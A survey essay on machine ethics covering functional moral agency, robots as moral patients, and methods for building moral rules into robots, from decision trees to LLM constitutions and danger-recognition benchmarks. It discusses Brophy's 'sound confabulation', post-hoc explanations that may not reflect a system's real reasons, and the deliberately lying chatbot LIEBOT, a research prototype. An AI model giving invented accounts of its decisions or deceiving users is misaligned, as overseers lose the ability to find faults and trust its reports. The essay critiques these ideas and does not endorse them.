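Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. Because this definition does not require feelings or intentions, they speak of "mindless morality".

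A delivery robot whose software stays the same between updates is not adaptable from its designer's point of view, but a pedestrian who cannot see the code may think it adapts. In 2008, Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf used this difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They argued that from the designer's point of view, or level of abstraction, a program that works through a fixed table of responses is clearly not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They added that the designer would keep a strong share of the responsibility even if the program could rewrite the whole table. This is a good objection because, if one purpose of judging conduct is to find out who could have prevented the harm, the designer's level of abstraction serves that purpose better than the pedestrian's.

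Misselhorn asks for more than the right kind of outward behaviour. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To act for a reason is to act from a belief combined with a pro-attitude, which is a state, such as a desire, that favours bringing something about.
2. The reason is a moral one if the pro-attitude is moral.
3. A machine can have internal states that function like beliefs and pro-attitudes, although it does not experience them and their meaning derives from its programmers and users.
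4. Agency comes in degrees, and states of this kind are enough for a limited degree of moral agency.
5. A machine with such states can therefore be a functional moral agent. It processes moral reasons in a way that works like human judgement, but without consciousness or responsibility.

The first premise goes back to David Hume. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes that the library has a copy. For the guide robot, the pro-attitude might be a goal of getting lost children to a member of staff, and the belief might be a stored classification of this child as lost.

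Misselhorn calls the machine's versions quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, partly in response to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a closed room, answering notes in Chinese by following a rulebook that matches symbols with symbols. People outside would think he understood Chinese, though he wouldn't understand a word. If Searle is right, a computer has no real beliefs either, but Misselhorn thinks it could still have states that serve the same function. She borrows the prefix from Kendall Walton, who described a reader's pity for Anna Karenina as a quasi-emotion because it feels like pity but the reader does not believe that Anna exists. The machine's states differ from the reader's pity in that they have the function without the feeling.

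Philosophers disagree about how closely a machine's internal states must resemble human ones for it to be a moral agent. By Daniel Dennett's undemanding standard, something is an intentional system if people can best predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. Moor applies this even to a word processor, which "believes" that we should spell a word differently. Misselhorn thinks this standard makes moral agency too easy to attain and gives engineers no guidance on what to build, because it treats the machine as a black box. Jerry Fodor's theory, in which thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols, makes moral agency extremely difficult to attain. Misselhorn recommends a standard between the two. A guide robot that plays a recording whenever it hears the word "lost" would presumably fail it, while one that represents a lost child's situation and ranks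 her need above a tourist's question might pass.

Functional moral agency covers the thinking side of morality, but it covers emotions only as far as engineers can model them without reproducing the experience of feeling them. Existing systems can reason morally only in narrow domains.

### The objection from consciousness

In "Moral zombies" (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that only beings who can feel pain and pleasure can understand what it means to inflict pain, and that only beings with this understanding can be moral agents. She concludes that algorithms, which feel nothing, are at most "moral zombies" that behave like moral agents without inner experience. She aims this argument at Misselhorn's fourth premise, the claim that internal states that merely function like beliefs and desires are enough for a degree of moral agency.

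Moor had already replied to an argument of this kind by pointing to chess computers, which play well without being conscious because they get the necessary information and process it in the right way. He similarly argued that people need free will to resist their temptations, but engineers could build a robot without temptations. Because a robot cannot feel empathy, he suggested giving it a database of human needs and their outward signs, from which it could infer what people need.

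The comparison with chess works only if moral conduct is like winning a game, where the position on the board determines who has won. Véliz would deny that it is. Someone can comfort a crying child perfectly without caring about her, and many people would say that something moral is missing, though the child still gets help. Misselhorn needs only the weaker claim that processing moral reasons is a part of morality that can exist without the rest. Véliz's argument counts against calling the robot a full agent, which Misselhorn does not do, and leaves open whether inference from a database would be good enough in practice. For Misselhorn, whether functional moral agency is achievable without consciousness remains a crucial question.

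Wallach argues in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that engineers have to build some moral decision-making into robots to prevent harm, even if robots cannot make true moral decisions without consciousness or a conscience.

### The objection from accountability

In "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021), Robert Sparrow objects to the idea that a moral problem is a task with a correct output. Sparrow argues that a real dilemma belongs to a particular person. A man who must choose between caring for his dying father and keeping a promise to his daughter cannot simply hand the choice to an adviser, because he will have to answer for it and may feel remorse. Sparrow also argues that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. A machine has no such life, so in his view it can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

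Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, writes that trusting a therapist means, among other things, that the therapist is responsible for her behaviour, can justify it and can apologise. A program can produce the words of an apology, but Sedlakova doubts that they mean anything, because it cannot meet the moral requirements of an apology.

Defenders of functional moral agency mostly concede that machines are not responsible for what they do. Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which they define as being the source of a moral action, from responsibility for that action. A rescue dog that finds a buried skier is the source of something good, even though the search is a game to the dog. If an artificial agent causes harm, people can modify, disconnect or delete it without blaming it. Moor likewise considers a malfunctioning robot only causally responsible and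 recommends repairing it.

This answers the claim that a machine must be open to blame before anyone can assess its conduct. It does not answer Sparrow's point about dilemmas, since nobody should want a robot to decide what the man owes his father. But many of a public robot's decisions are not personal in this way. A railway company could set a general rule for which traveller the robot helps first, or how long it waits at a lift. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, similarly concludes that artificial agents are unlikely to have full moral competence but may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. If the machine is not responsible, some person still has to be, and where nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, there is a responsibility gap.

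### The objection from the makers' intentions

In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Their design carries intentions, so unlike a stone, they are not morally neutral. But an action begins with someone's intention to act, and a computer's readiness to behave in a certain way comes from its designers and users. When the guide robot takes a child to the staff, Johnson would look for the intentions of the robot's designers and users. Her argument challenges Misselhorn's third premise, because Misselhorn admits that the meaning of a machine's states is derived.

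Misselhorn replies that designers cannot determine everything an advanced program does. The programmers of a system that beats Go champions could not beat those champions themselves and cannot anticipate all its moves. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. She concludes that it makes sense to call such a system an agent.

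The reply shows that the programmers do not choose each move, but Johnson need not claim that they do. They chose the goal of winning, and the program cannot reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some technical authors who similarly say that language models generate no norms of their own and are not individual agents shaped by their interactions. Children also get their first norms from other people, but they can later reject them. So Johnson seems right about whose ends the robot serves. Misselhorn's third premise still holds as a narrower claim about how a machine processes the reasons that people have given it. That claim is enough to distinguish a cash dispenser from a robot that can rank the child's need above the tourist's question.

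### Functional criteria for language models

Most of this debate assumed that people could read a machine's rules. Nobody can point to where a language model stores the rule about lost children, so it is hard to say whether the model has quasi-beliefs in Misselhorn's sense. Brophy therefore drops the question of agency, assumes that systems based on language models have no moral understanding, and asks only whether their behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. Brophy proposes to test ten criteria roughly as follows.

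| Criterion | What the system should do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses | Human reviewers judge its answers to dilemmas |
| Context sensitivity | Adjust to social, cultural and situational details | The same reviews, with attention to context |
| Normative integrity | Keep to its stated values in different situations and resist bias | Audits of training data and checks of consistency |
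| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own limits | Ethically ambiguous questions |
| Systemic resilience | Keep its standards under attack or stress | Deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | Results on other criteria, with user surveys |
| Corrigibility | Change when people correct it | Speed and effectiveness of the change |
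| Partial transparency | Give a usable account of its decisions | Clarity and usefulness of that account |
| Functional autonomy | Do complex, morally relevant tasks without constant supervision | Tasks completed without frequent help |
| Moral imagination | Find sound answers to new problems and question flawed norms | Qualitative assessment in unfamiliar scenarios |

Brophy illustrates the criteria with hypothetical situations facing a self-driving public bus and reports that ChatGPT-4o handled them impressively. This is evidence of how a model responds to a described situation, but a bus would also have to notice the situation through its cameras and act in time. Brophy acknowledges that many of the criteria are hard to measure in open-ended surroundings and that existing tools cannot guarantee moral competence.

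Some of the criteria can conflict. Brophy's example of moral imagination comes from *Huckleberry Finn*. A model trained on texts from the American slave states might condemn Huck for helping Jim escape, whereas a better model would identify those states' norms as wrong. Reviewers who shared those norms would give the better model a low mark for moral concordance, so the test's result depends on who the reviewers are.

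The most questionable proposal is that a machine may explain its decisions through what Brophy calls "sound confabulation", a justification that the system constructs after the decision and that is coherent and ethically well reasoned but may not describe what caused it. Susan Leigh Anderson is stricter and expects a machine to cite the principle it actually used. Brophy argues that confabulated reasons still help people find faults, but they might make faults harder to find. If a guide robot ignored a child because a train drowned out her voice, but explained that it was respecting her independence, engineers would look for the fault in the wrong part of the system.

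Brophy also anticipates the complaint that all this is "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous man. He accepts the comparison, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would. He adds that people also often invent their moral reasons after the fact, and that requiring real understanding would rule out most advanced AI, which companies already use. The point about human reasoning is fair, but we can question people about their invented reasons and hold them to their answers. And because these systems are already in use, we have reason to test them rather than accept a lower standard.

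### Robots as moral patients

Whether a humanoid is a moral patient and whether it is a moral agent are separate questions, but Scheessele (2018) links them in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*. Scheessele claims that some machines have about as much moral status as plants and trees, and proposes that people have obligations towards a machine only if it has functional morality, which includes the ability to assess moral challenges. This threshold is odd because people have obligations to infants and animals that cannot assess moral challenges at all.

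The four main views differ on how to judge someone who kicks a humanoid. Suppose the owner has agreed to the kick, so that property rights are not at issue.

#### Inner properties

On the most common view, moral standing depends on a being's inner properties, above all whether it can feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a trend towards treating sentience as at least a necessary condition for moral status. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Social Robots and Society* that most authors doubt that existing robots have the relevant properties. If they are right, kicking a humanoid robot does not wrong it. Vincent Müller says that we can no more wrong a social robot than a pencil or a toaster, although we may wrong an owner who is attached to it.

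If engineers built a robot that could suffer, it would be a moral patient. Some philosophers think this is possible, and Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that could produce artificial experience. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so engineers might not know if they had built such a robot.

John Danaher tries to avoid this difficulty by arguing that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, people should treat it as one, whatever is going on inside it. Kicking a humanoid would then be wrong if its behaviour consistently matched that of a person or an animal, though a recorded yelp alone would not be enough. Véliz rejects this approach because a moral zombie would pass the test and still feel nothing. The central question is whether behaviour is evidence of feeling or a substitute for it. People take a dog's yelp seriously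 because they think the dog is in pain, so only treating behaviour as evidence seems defensible.

#### The relational view

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel start by asking how people relate to a robot and whether people already welcome it into the moral community, rather than by establishing what the robot is. One of their reasons is that nobody can look into another being's mind, and philosophers cannot agree on a definition of consciousness. They argue that, in practice, people extend moral consideration through the way they live with others. Some Japanese owners held funerals for Sony's robot dogs when the company stopped supporting the older models. Loh regards this kind of attachment to a robot as a capability to welcome, not a mistake.

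On the relational view, whether kicking a humanoid is wrong depends on its place among people. Kicking a robot that a family has lived with for years might wrong it, while kicking an identical one in a test laboratory might not. This fits many people's reactions, but it makes the robot's moral standing depend on other people's feelings. The same reasoning would be alarming if applied to humans, because slaves and outcasts did not lose their moral standing when their neighbours refused to recognise it. Defenders of the relational view can reply that lists of required properties have also been used to exclude people, but this shows only that some lists were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions what "robots have rights" could mean if people's behaviour is all there is to it.

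Sedlakova uses relational ideas more cautiously. She asks whether a particular form of interaction does harm or supports the values of the setting, rather than what standing a robot has. If someone kicked a robot in a hospital corridor, that would mean considering the patients who saw it and the staff who rely on the machine.

#### Cruelty and human character

Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people may have reason to protect social robots for the sake of humans. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have no direct duties to animals but that being cruel to animals makes a person more callous towards other people. Darling argues similarly that people respond to lifelike robots as though they were alive, so hurting one may make them less sensitive to real suffering.

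The first step has good support. At a workshop in 2013, Darling and a colleague let participants play with robot dinosaurs and then asked them to destroy them. The participants refused, and one of them struck a robot only after the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots. The workshop shows that people hesitate, but it offers no evidence for the second step, that those who overcome their hesitation later treat humans worse. A similar argument about violent video games has gone on for decades without agreement.

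Sparrow's version does not depend on the prediction. He thinks that kicking a robot dog reflects badly on the person whatever it leads to, because the act represents cruelty, but that treating a robot kindly does not reflect well on anyone. On both accounts, a vicious kick at a pleading humanoid is wrong or at least shameful, although it does not wrong the humanoid. A technician who kicks the same machine to test its balance is not being cruel, so neither argument gives a reason to condemn him.

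#### Building robots to which people owe nothing

In "Robots should be slaves" (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that humans decide what robots are like, and that it would be wrong for manufacturers to build robots to which people then had obligations. For example, she says a robot's data should be backed up so that nobody has to hesitate between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she chose the word to insist that robots are tools, though she does not claim that a robot could never matter morally.

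Bryson holds that kicking a properly designed humanoid does not wrong it, and that if bystanders believe it is suffering, the company that made it look and sound that way is at fault. But people become attached to machines even when the makers are open about what they are, as the funerals for robot dogs suggest. Nyholm seeks a more moderate course than Bryson's, in which research on social robots continues but the robots could carry a warning about what they can and cannot do. In earlier work, Nyholm advised against building humanoids unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit, for instance in therapy. A column on wheels can direct travellers to a platform just as well, and fewer people would wonder whether kicking it hurts it.

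## How moral rules are built into a robot

Engineers can program a guide robot to help a lost child before a tourist by writing that ranking as a rule, having the program learn it from examples, or combining the two. Most authors call these methods top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, respectively. Winfield and colleagues, however, use "top-down" for training and "bottom-up" for fixed rules, so the meaning of these terms depends on the author.

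### Top-down methods

A top-down program derives an action from a description of the situation and a moral principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian rule of producing the most happiness. Winfield and colleagues describe a robot of this type, built by Selmer Bringsjord's group, that guards a prisoner of war. If someone attacks the robot, it must either retaliate or hold back. Its program contains logical formulas that state when an action is forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Engineers can verify such formulas mathematically and so know in advance what the robot will conclude, but this does not show that the formulas are morally right.

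Rules can conflict, as they do in Asimov's "Runaround". A robot named Speedy has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool on Mercury. It runs in circles because the second law requires it to obey the order and the third requires it to protect itself. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells how a human breaks the deadlock by walking into the same danger, which triggers the first law's requirement to protect humans. Asimov ranked the three laws, but in the story a serious danger can offset a casually given order. Ranking the rules doesn't resolve the conflict if the robot also weighs how strongly each one applies.

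It is also difficult to apply a general principle to a particular case. An action's consequences have no natural end in space or time, so a utilitarian program needs a cut-off that utilitarianism does not supply. A list of duties is easier to apply but too blunt. Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that a program with the rule "do not harm" would forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient unless someone had added an exception for surgery.

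The frame problem is a more general version of this difficulty. It began as a technical problem in logic, where a statement of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. A program with the rule that opening a door changes the door's position cannot infer from it that the walls keep their colour. Researchers have largely solved this technical problem, but the philosophical one remains, because any new piece of information might matter and no general rule identifies the pieces that do. A guide robot may have a rule to take travellers by the shortest route. A wet floor, a crowd of football fans or a traveller's white cane would each be a reason to go another way, and nobody can list all such reasons beforehand. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons conclude that principles without exceptions cannot capture all of morality, though they admit that principles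 can capture part of it. That part may be enough for a robot that does one job in one building.

### Bottom-up and hybrid methods

A bottom-up program starts with data, such as recorded behaviour, people's verdicts on cases, or rewards and penalties for what the program does. It finds patterns in the data and uses them to respond to new cases. This approach suits moral particularists, who deny that strict moral principles exist and think that a good person perceives what matters in each situation. People acquire this ability through upbringing, and some engineers try to imitate upbringing or evolution in software.

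This kind of learning is hard to control. Engineers cannot say exactly when a program has learned enough, predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case, or reconstruct why it acted as it did. Misselhorn would therefore confine bottom-up systems to the laboratory. The data are also a problem because they show how people behave, which may not be how they should behave. If station staff tend to serve well-dressed travellers first, a robot that learns from videos of them will probably do the same.

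Language models learn most of their moral vocabulary from text. In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave three open models versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway tram by sacrificing one. They compared the answers with human survey data. Mistral intervened too readily, Qwen intervened less and LLaMA fell in between. When the researchers added details of age, gender and nationality, nationality in particular changed the models' decisions, which the developers probably didn't want.

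A hybrid method fixes some values in advance and lets the machine learn how to apply them. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth system comes close. It learns a general principle from cases that ethicists have judged, and a machine can then apply the principle as a top-down rule. To test the system, the Andersons asked five ethicists whether they would have made the same decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the area. It was lowest on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind, and people also disagree about this question. The panel was small, and its agreement shows only that the program decides as those ethicists would.

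### LADYBIRD, an annotated decision tree

The simplest top-down method is to write out every choice the machine can face. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, does this for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds and similar small animals. His annotated decision tree is a diagram of the machine's yes-or-no choices, with numbered notes at the branches. The notes give moral reasons for the choices but can also cover cost or operational safety. Bendel thinks that making the moral reasons explicit in a sense turns the vacuum cleaner into a moral machine.

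The tree begins with the activity of vacuuming. The reasons in the last column come from Bendel's discussion of the design.

| Branch | If no | If yes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something in the robot's path? | Keep vacuuming | Check whether it is an animal | The robot's main task is to clear debris from the floor |
| Is it an animal? | Consider other factors | Check its size | Many people think it wrong to kill animals, above all harmless and useful ones |
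| Is it small enough to be sucked in? | No special protection needed | Stop, and tell the user if necessary | The suction cannot swallow a cat but would kill a ladybird |

The branch for lifeless objects can also be useful, since a robot that identifies things first can avoid sucking up a dropped ring or coin. For animals, Bendel considers two alternatives to stopping. The robot could try to scare the animal away, which works with some species, or collect it in a separate container so that the owner can release it outside. Collecting the animal would let the robot go on cleaning but might injure it.

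The robot relies on its sensors to answer the second and third questions. Bendel proposes a colour sensor for the red or yellow wing cases, pattern recognition for the spots, and image recognition for the whole animal. The robot needs all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Even a robot that follows its decision tree correctly will kill a ladybird if its sensors misidentify it as pizza.

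Bendel admits that size is also a crude test. It would protect a clothes moth as well as a ladybird, although he counts moths among the pests that people have reason to fight. Some owners use the vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders. Bendel suggests that manufacturers could offer a version for them too, though he notes that this contradicts the idea of an animal-friendly machine.

He answers the dispute about spiders by saying that the household needs no universal ethics. The robot does what its owner would do, and buyers can choose an animal-friendly model as they choose fair-trade coffee. This is a good reply to the claim that moral machines must wait until philosophers agree, but it works because the robot's behavior affects only the owner and the insects. The decision tree is also limited, as the frame problem would lead us to expect, because it can respond only to things that somebody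 has put into a question. Within this limit, it has an advantage over every learning system because the owner can read in the manual what the robot will do and why.

*Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel* uses the term "proxy machine" for a machine that carries out moral rules people have set, without consciousness or responsibility of its own, and "proxy morality" for the kind of morality it has.

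### The morality menu

A fixed decision tree makes a robot treat spiders the same way for every owner. A morality menu, which Bendel and his students have worked on since 2018, instead lets each user set the machine's morally relevant behaviour. *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* (2026) describes the first design studies, which were for LADYBIRD and for virtual assistants such as Google Duplex, a program that phones businesses to make bookings. Working versions followed in 2020 for the chatbot MOBO and in 2022 for Lio, a care robot made by F&P Robotics.

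The menu for telephone assistants includes a slider that makes the voice more human or more machine-like. Bendel argues that a deliberately mechanical voice can help prevent the illusion that the system feels anything. In the summer of 2026, Apple gave users sliders for the pace and expressiveness of Siri's voice. Bendel sees a resemblance, although Apple's sliders mainly serve personal taste.

The menu lets the user fill in some branches of the decision tree, but the designers still choose which branches those are and what the default settings are. Settings can also affect people who never see the menu, which is a harder problem. If a customer picks the human voice for his telephone assistant, the restaurant employee who answers may be fooled. Bendel wants users to decide how machines behave "toward them or others", but a user has a much better claim to decide how a machine treats him than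 how it treats other people. A menu also does not determine whose settings should apply in a station, where thousands of people share one robot.

### LIEBOT, a machine built to lie

Bendel also designed LIEBOT (LÜGENBOT in German), a chatbot that systematically tells lies. It exists as a prototype. Bendel calls this general type a Munchausen machine, after the baron known for his tall stories. The project used LIEBOT to explore the capabilities, risks and ethical problems of deceptive dialogue systems.

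There is a practical reason to build a program that turns correct information into false statements. Someone who wants a chatbot to be reliable needs to know how this can happen and where a user might notice. Security researchers attack their own systems for similar reasons. One objection is that the same knowledge helps people who want to deceive.

It is debatable whether LIEBOT lies at all. Lying usually means asserting what one believes to be false, and on most accounts with the intention to deceive. LIEBOT has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and the intention to deceive was its designers'. To say false things reliably, however, a program needs some way to identify the true answer and avoid it. A language model that invents a departure time is not designed to avoid the true answer, so its false statements are errors. LIEBOT's counterpart is GOODBOT, an earlier chatbot by Bendel that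 repeatedly reminded users that it was only a machine.

### Robots that predict the results of their actions

A decision tree needs an entry for every kind of situation. In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu published an experiment with a robot that instead predicted the outcomes of its possible actions and compared them. They used small wheeled robots in an arena with an area that counted as a hole. One robot was the rescuer, and the others stood in for people who were not looking where they were going.

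The rescuer carried a simulation of itself, the other robots and the arena. Again and again, it ran through its possible next movements in the simulation, predicted where everyone would end up and scored each outcome for danger. It then applied a selection rule:

- If the "person" would be equally safe whatever the rescuer did, the rescuer chose an action that was safe for itself.
- If not, it chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the "person", even at some risk to itself.

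The rule resembles Asimov's first and third laws. The rescuer blocked the other robot's path because the simulation showed that the other robot would turn aside to avoid a collision and so miss the hole, although the rule contains no instruction to block anyone's path.

With one robot in danger, the rescuer succeeded. With two, the same law applied to both robots, whereas Speedy had been caught between two different laws. The rescuer sometimes saved one robot and in a few runs saved both, but *New Scientist* reported at the time that in 14 of 33 runs both fell in. The rescuer kept recalculating and had no memory of its last choice, so it could set off towards one robot, switch to the other and arrive too late for either.

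Engineers could stop the robot from hesitating by making it stick to its first choice. This would save more robots, but the choice of which to save would be arbitrary. It might depend, for instance, on which one the robot simulated first. If the robot were rescuing people, someone would have to decide whether a child comes before an adult, or the nearer person before the more helpless one. The selection rule can't be used to decide this because it ranks outcomes for one person at a time.

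Critics call such machines "safety plus", meaning that they are merely very safe. In reply, Winfield and colleagues imagine a girl with a phone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement, and a pedestrian who stops her. Bystanders would call this a good deed, although it only keeps her safe. Winfield and colleagues concede that the goodness of a deed lies in the intention and that a robot has none, so they locate the intention in its designers. A moral philosopher they consulted was more cautious. He argued that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, because nearly every plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, but that this doesn't mean it can pick the right action overall. His caution seems fair, since the simulation contains no promises, rights or consent.

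The method also assumes that the robot can identify who is in danger, which Winfield and colleagues stress is difficult even in a laboratory. A frail old man near a staircase is at greater risk than a teenager, unless a nurse is holding his arm, and a robot would have to detect all of this before it could run a simulation.

### Learning from reasons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and many robots learn to move this way. The obvious way to add morality is to reduce the reward when the robot causes harm. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects that this commits the designer to consequentialism from the start, since an action's rightness then depends on a score for its outcome. Dargasz still uses reinforcement learning to teach the robot skills but adds a separate unit that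 reasons about obligations.

The test case is a simulated robot that has to carry a parcel over a narrow bridge. People walk about on the bridge, and the robot could knock them into the river. Some fall in by themselves and will drown unless the robot pulls them out. The reasoning unit uses default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. The first requires the robot to rescue anyone in the water, and the second forbids it to push anyone off the bridge. The unit may also contain a priority order for cases where the robot cannot obey both.

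A decision comes about in four steps:

1. The robot registers the morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water.
2. The reasoning unit applies the default rules to these facts and settles any conflict by priority.
3. It passes each remaining obligation to a component that can carry it out. A "shield" blocks every movement that would push someone off the bridge. For rescues, a trained network steers the robot to the person in the water.
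4. If there is no obligation to act on, the robot goes on delivering the parcel.

The third step has to divide the work because the two duties differ in kind. A shield can stop a robot from doing something forbidden, but avoiding forbidden movements isn't enough to make a robot rescue someone.

The robot does not have to start with these rules. Suppose it ignores a drowning person because it has no rule about people in water. A "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. It can learn priorities in the same way. The method is a hybrid because the form of the reasoning is fixed but its content comes from feedback on cases. Unlike most learning systems, the robot stores what it has learned as rules that people can read.

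Dargasz built a prototype and compared it with a robot that treats moral and practical goals as separate rewards. The first results were promising because the prototype learned its obligations from feedback and kept to them. But the tests took place in a simulation, and the moral judge was a rule-based program, whereas a real panel would sometimes contradict itself. Dargasz also discusses a weakness of the approach. It ignores consequences and their probabilities, so a reason to rescue someone counts the same whether the attempt is almost certain to succeed or almost hopeless.

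Dargasz offers the most troubling example in the method's favour. A robot that ranks rescue above not pushing might shove one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. Dargasz calls the reasoning arguably sound and the action morally justifiable, because the robot moves from facts to obligations in an orderly way. Many people would say the conclusion is terrible even though the reasoning is orderly. Readable reasons make it easier to find the faulty priority, but a person still has to judge that it is faulty.

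### Kant's universal law as a formula

Olson tries to use Kant's categorical imperative instead of a list of duties. His system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, expresses the imperative's first version, which requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Because a maxim includes the purpose, the logic can distinguish a firm that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity, which a rule about actions alone cannot do.

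Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when a maxim fails the test. On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. On the teleological reading, it conflicts with a natural purpose such as happiness. Olson chooses the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend. It holds that an action is permissible if and only if it would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. This reading also covers murder, which people can easily imagine as a general practice. Someone who murders for money would fail in such a world, because others would murder him for it.

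Olson's main example is Karli, who needs money for a journey and considers promising her friend Jan to repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. The test goes as follows:

1. Karli's maxim is "I will make Jan a false promise in order to have money to travel."
2. A rational agent who acts on this maxim must take the promise to be a cause of having the money.
3. The program turns the maxim into a law by replacing the names with variables: ∀a: Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b: Does(a, FalsePromise(b)). In words, everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody.
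4. In a world with this law, nobody would believe such promises, so they would bring in no money.
5. The promise would no longer be a means to its purpose, so the maxim is impermissible.

The argument contains no rule against lying. A shop robot that praises every jacket to sell it would seem to fail the same test, because praise from such robots would soon stop persuading anyone.

The logic still relies on a good deal of outside input. Someone has to supply the fourth step, which is a fact about human trust. Olson acknowledges that the system needs enough non-moral background knowledge, which brings back the frame problem, because the program must have the relevant facts without being overloaded by irrelevant ones. The result also depends on how the action is described. If Karli's maxim mentioned Jan, a Tuesday and a ticket to Lisbon, hardly anyone else would ever act on it, and the trick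 would still work. Olson prevents this tailoring by replacing names with variables and leaving circumstances out of the maxim, although circumstances often matter morally. So far he has demonstrated the logic with proofs on three cases from Kantian ethics. If a robot had to choose a movement within a second, a person or another program would first have to formulate its maxims.

### Written constitutions

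In 2009, roboticists said they did not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English, which no one could program. With a language model, a designer can now write a rule in ordinary words and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

*Miss Tammy as a Use Case for Moral Prompt Engineering* (Rellstab and Bendel, 2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that was given moral instructions and a collection of netiquettes, the rules of conduct that online communities write for their members. In tests with pupils aged 14 to 16, this version did better than the standard model on politeness, appropriateness and clarity.

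Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to robots. They call a set of such rules a constitution, and their aim is "semantic safety", meaning the countless common-sense precautions that nobody can list in full. A robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, for instance, or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Since people cannot think of every such case, the researchers have models generate both the dangerous situations and the rules:

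1. They take an ordinary picture of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person with a head-mounted camera.
2. A model suggests a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model describes several contexts for the new picture and writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
4. It also writes rules that would rule out the undesirable instructions. The researchers then assemble constitutions from these rules.

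The robot's model receives the constitution, the picture and the instruction, and checks whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flags this as a violation of the fire-hazard rule and suggests turning off the stove first.

The researchers tested constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, which also contains questions drawn from hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. The full benchmark has almost three million instructions, and its test set has 2,273, of which 1,140 have human labels. With the best generated constitution, the models reached 84.3% agreement with people's judgements of what is undesirable, more than they reached with no constitution or a human-written one. Automatically revising the rules in response to difficult counterexamples raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

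A constitution of this kind is a hybrid. People can read and change the rules, as with LADYBIRD, but a model that has learned from data interprets them, so applying the rules to particular cases is unpredictable, as in bottom-up methods. Sermanet and colleagues find that short, general constitutions rely on the model being well-intentioned, while long, detailed ones hold up better if someone has tampered with the model. They do not recommend a single constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ.

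### Testing whether a model recognises danger

At an agreement rate of 84.3%, the model and the human raters disagreed on roughly one question in six. This isn't the rate at which a robot would injure people, because the benchmark is full of rare and dangerous scenes that a robot may not meet for years. A later version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tests physical danger more closely. Models turned records from American emergency departments into scenarios, and five people judged each scenario or video. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must identify the most likely injury, rate its severity, and predict what would happen if a robot alerted the grandmother.

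The results below are for models of September 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Recognise the risk and judge an action | 92.3% on average for the type of risk among the three leading models; at best 74% for an action's effect and 66% for the danger that remains |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Recognise the risk and say when it is last possible to step in | Accuracy 27% lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second of the right moment in 56% of clips |
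| Constraints | 164 generated images, each with a stated limit | Point only to objects that the robot can handle safely | Limits violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

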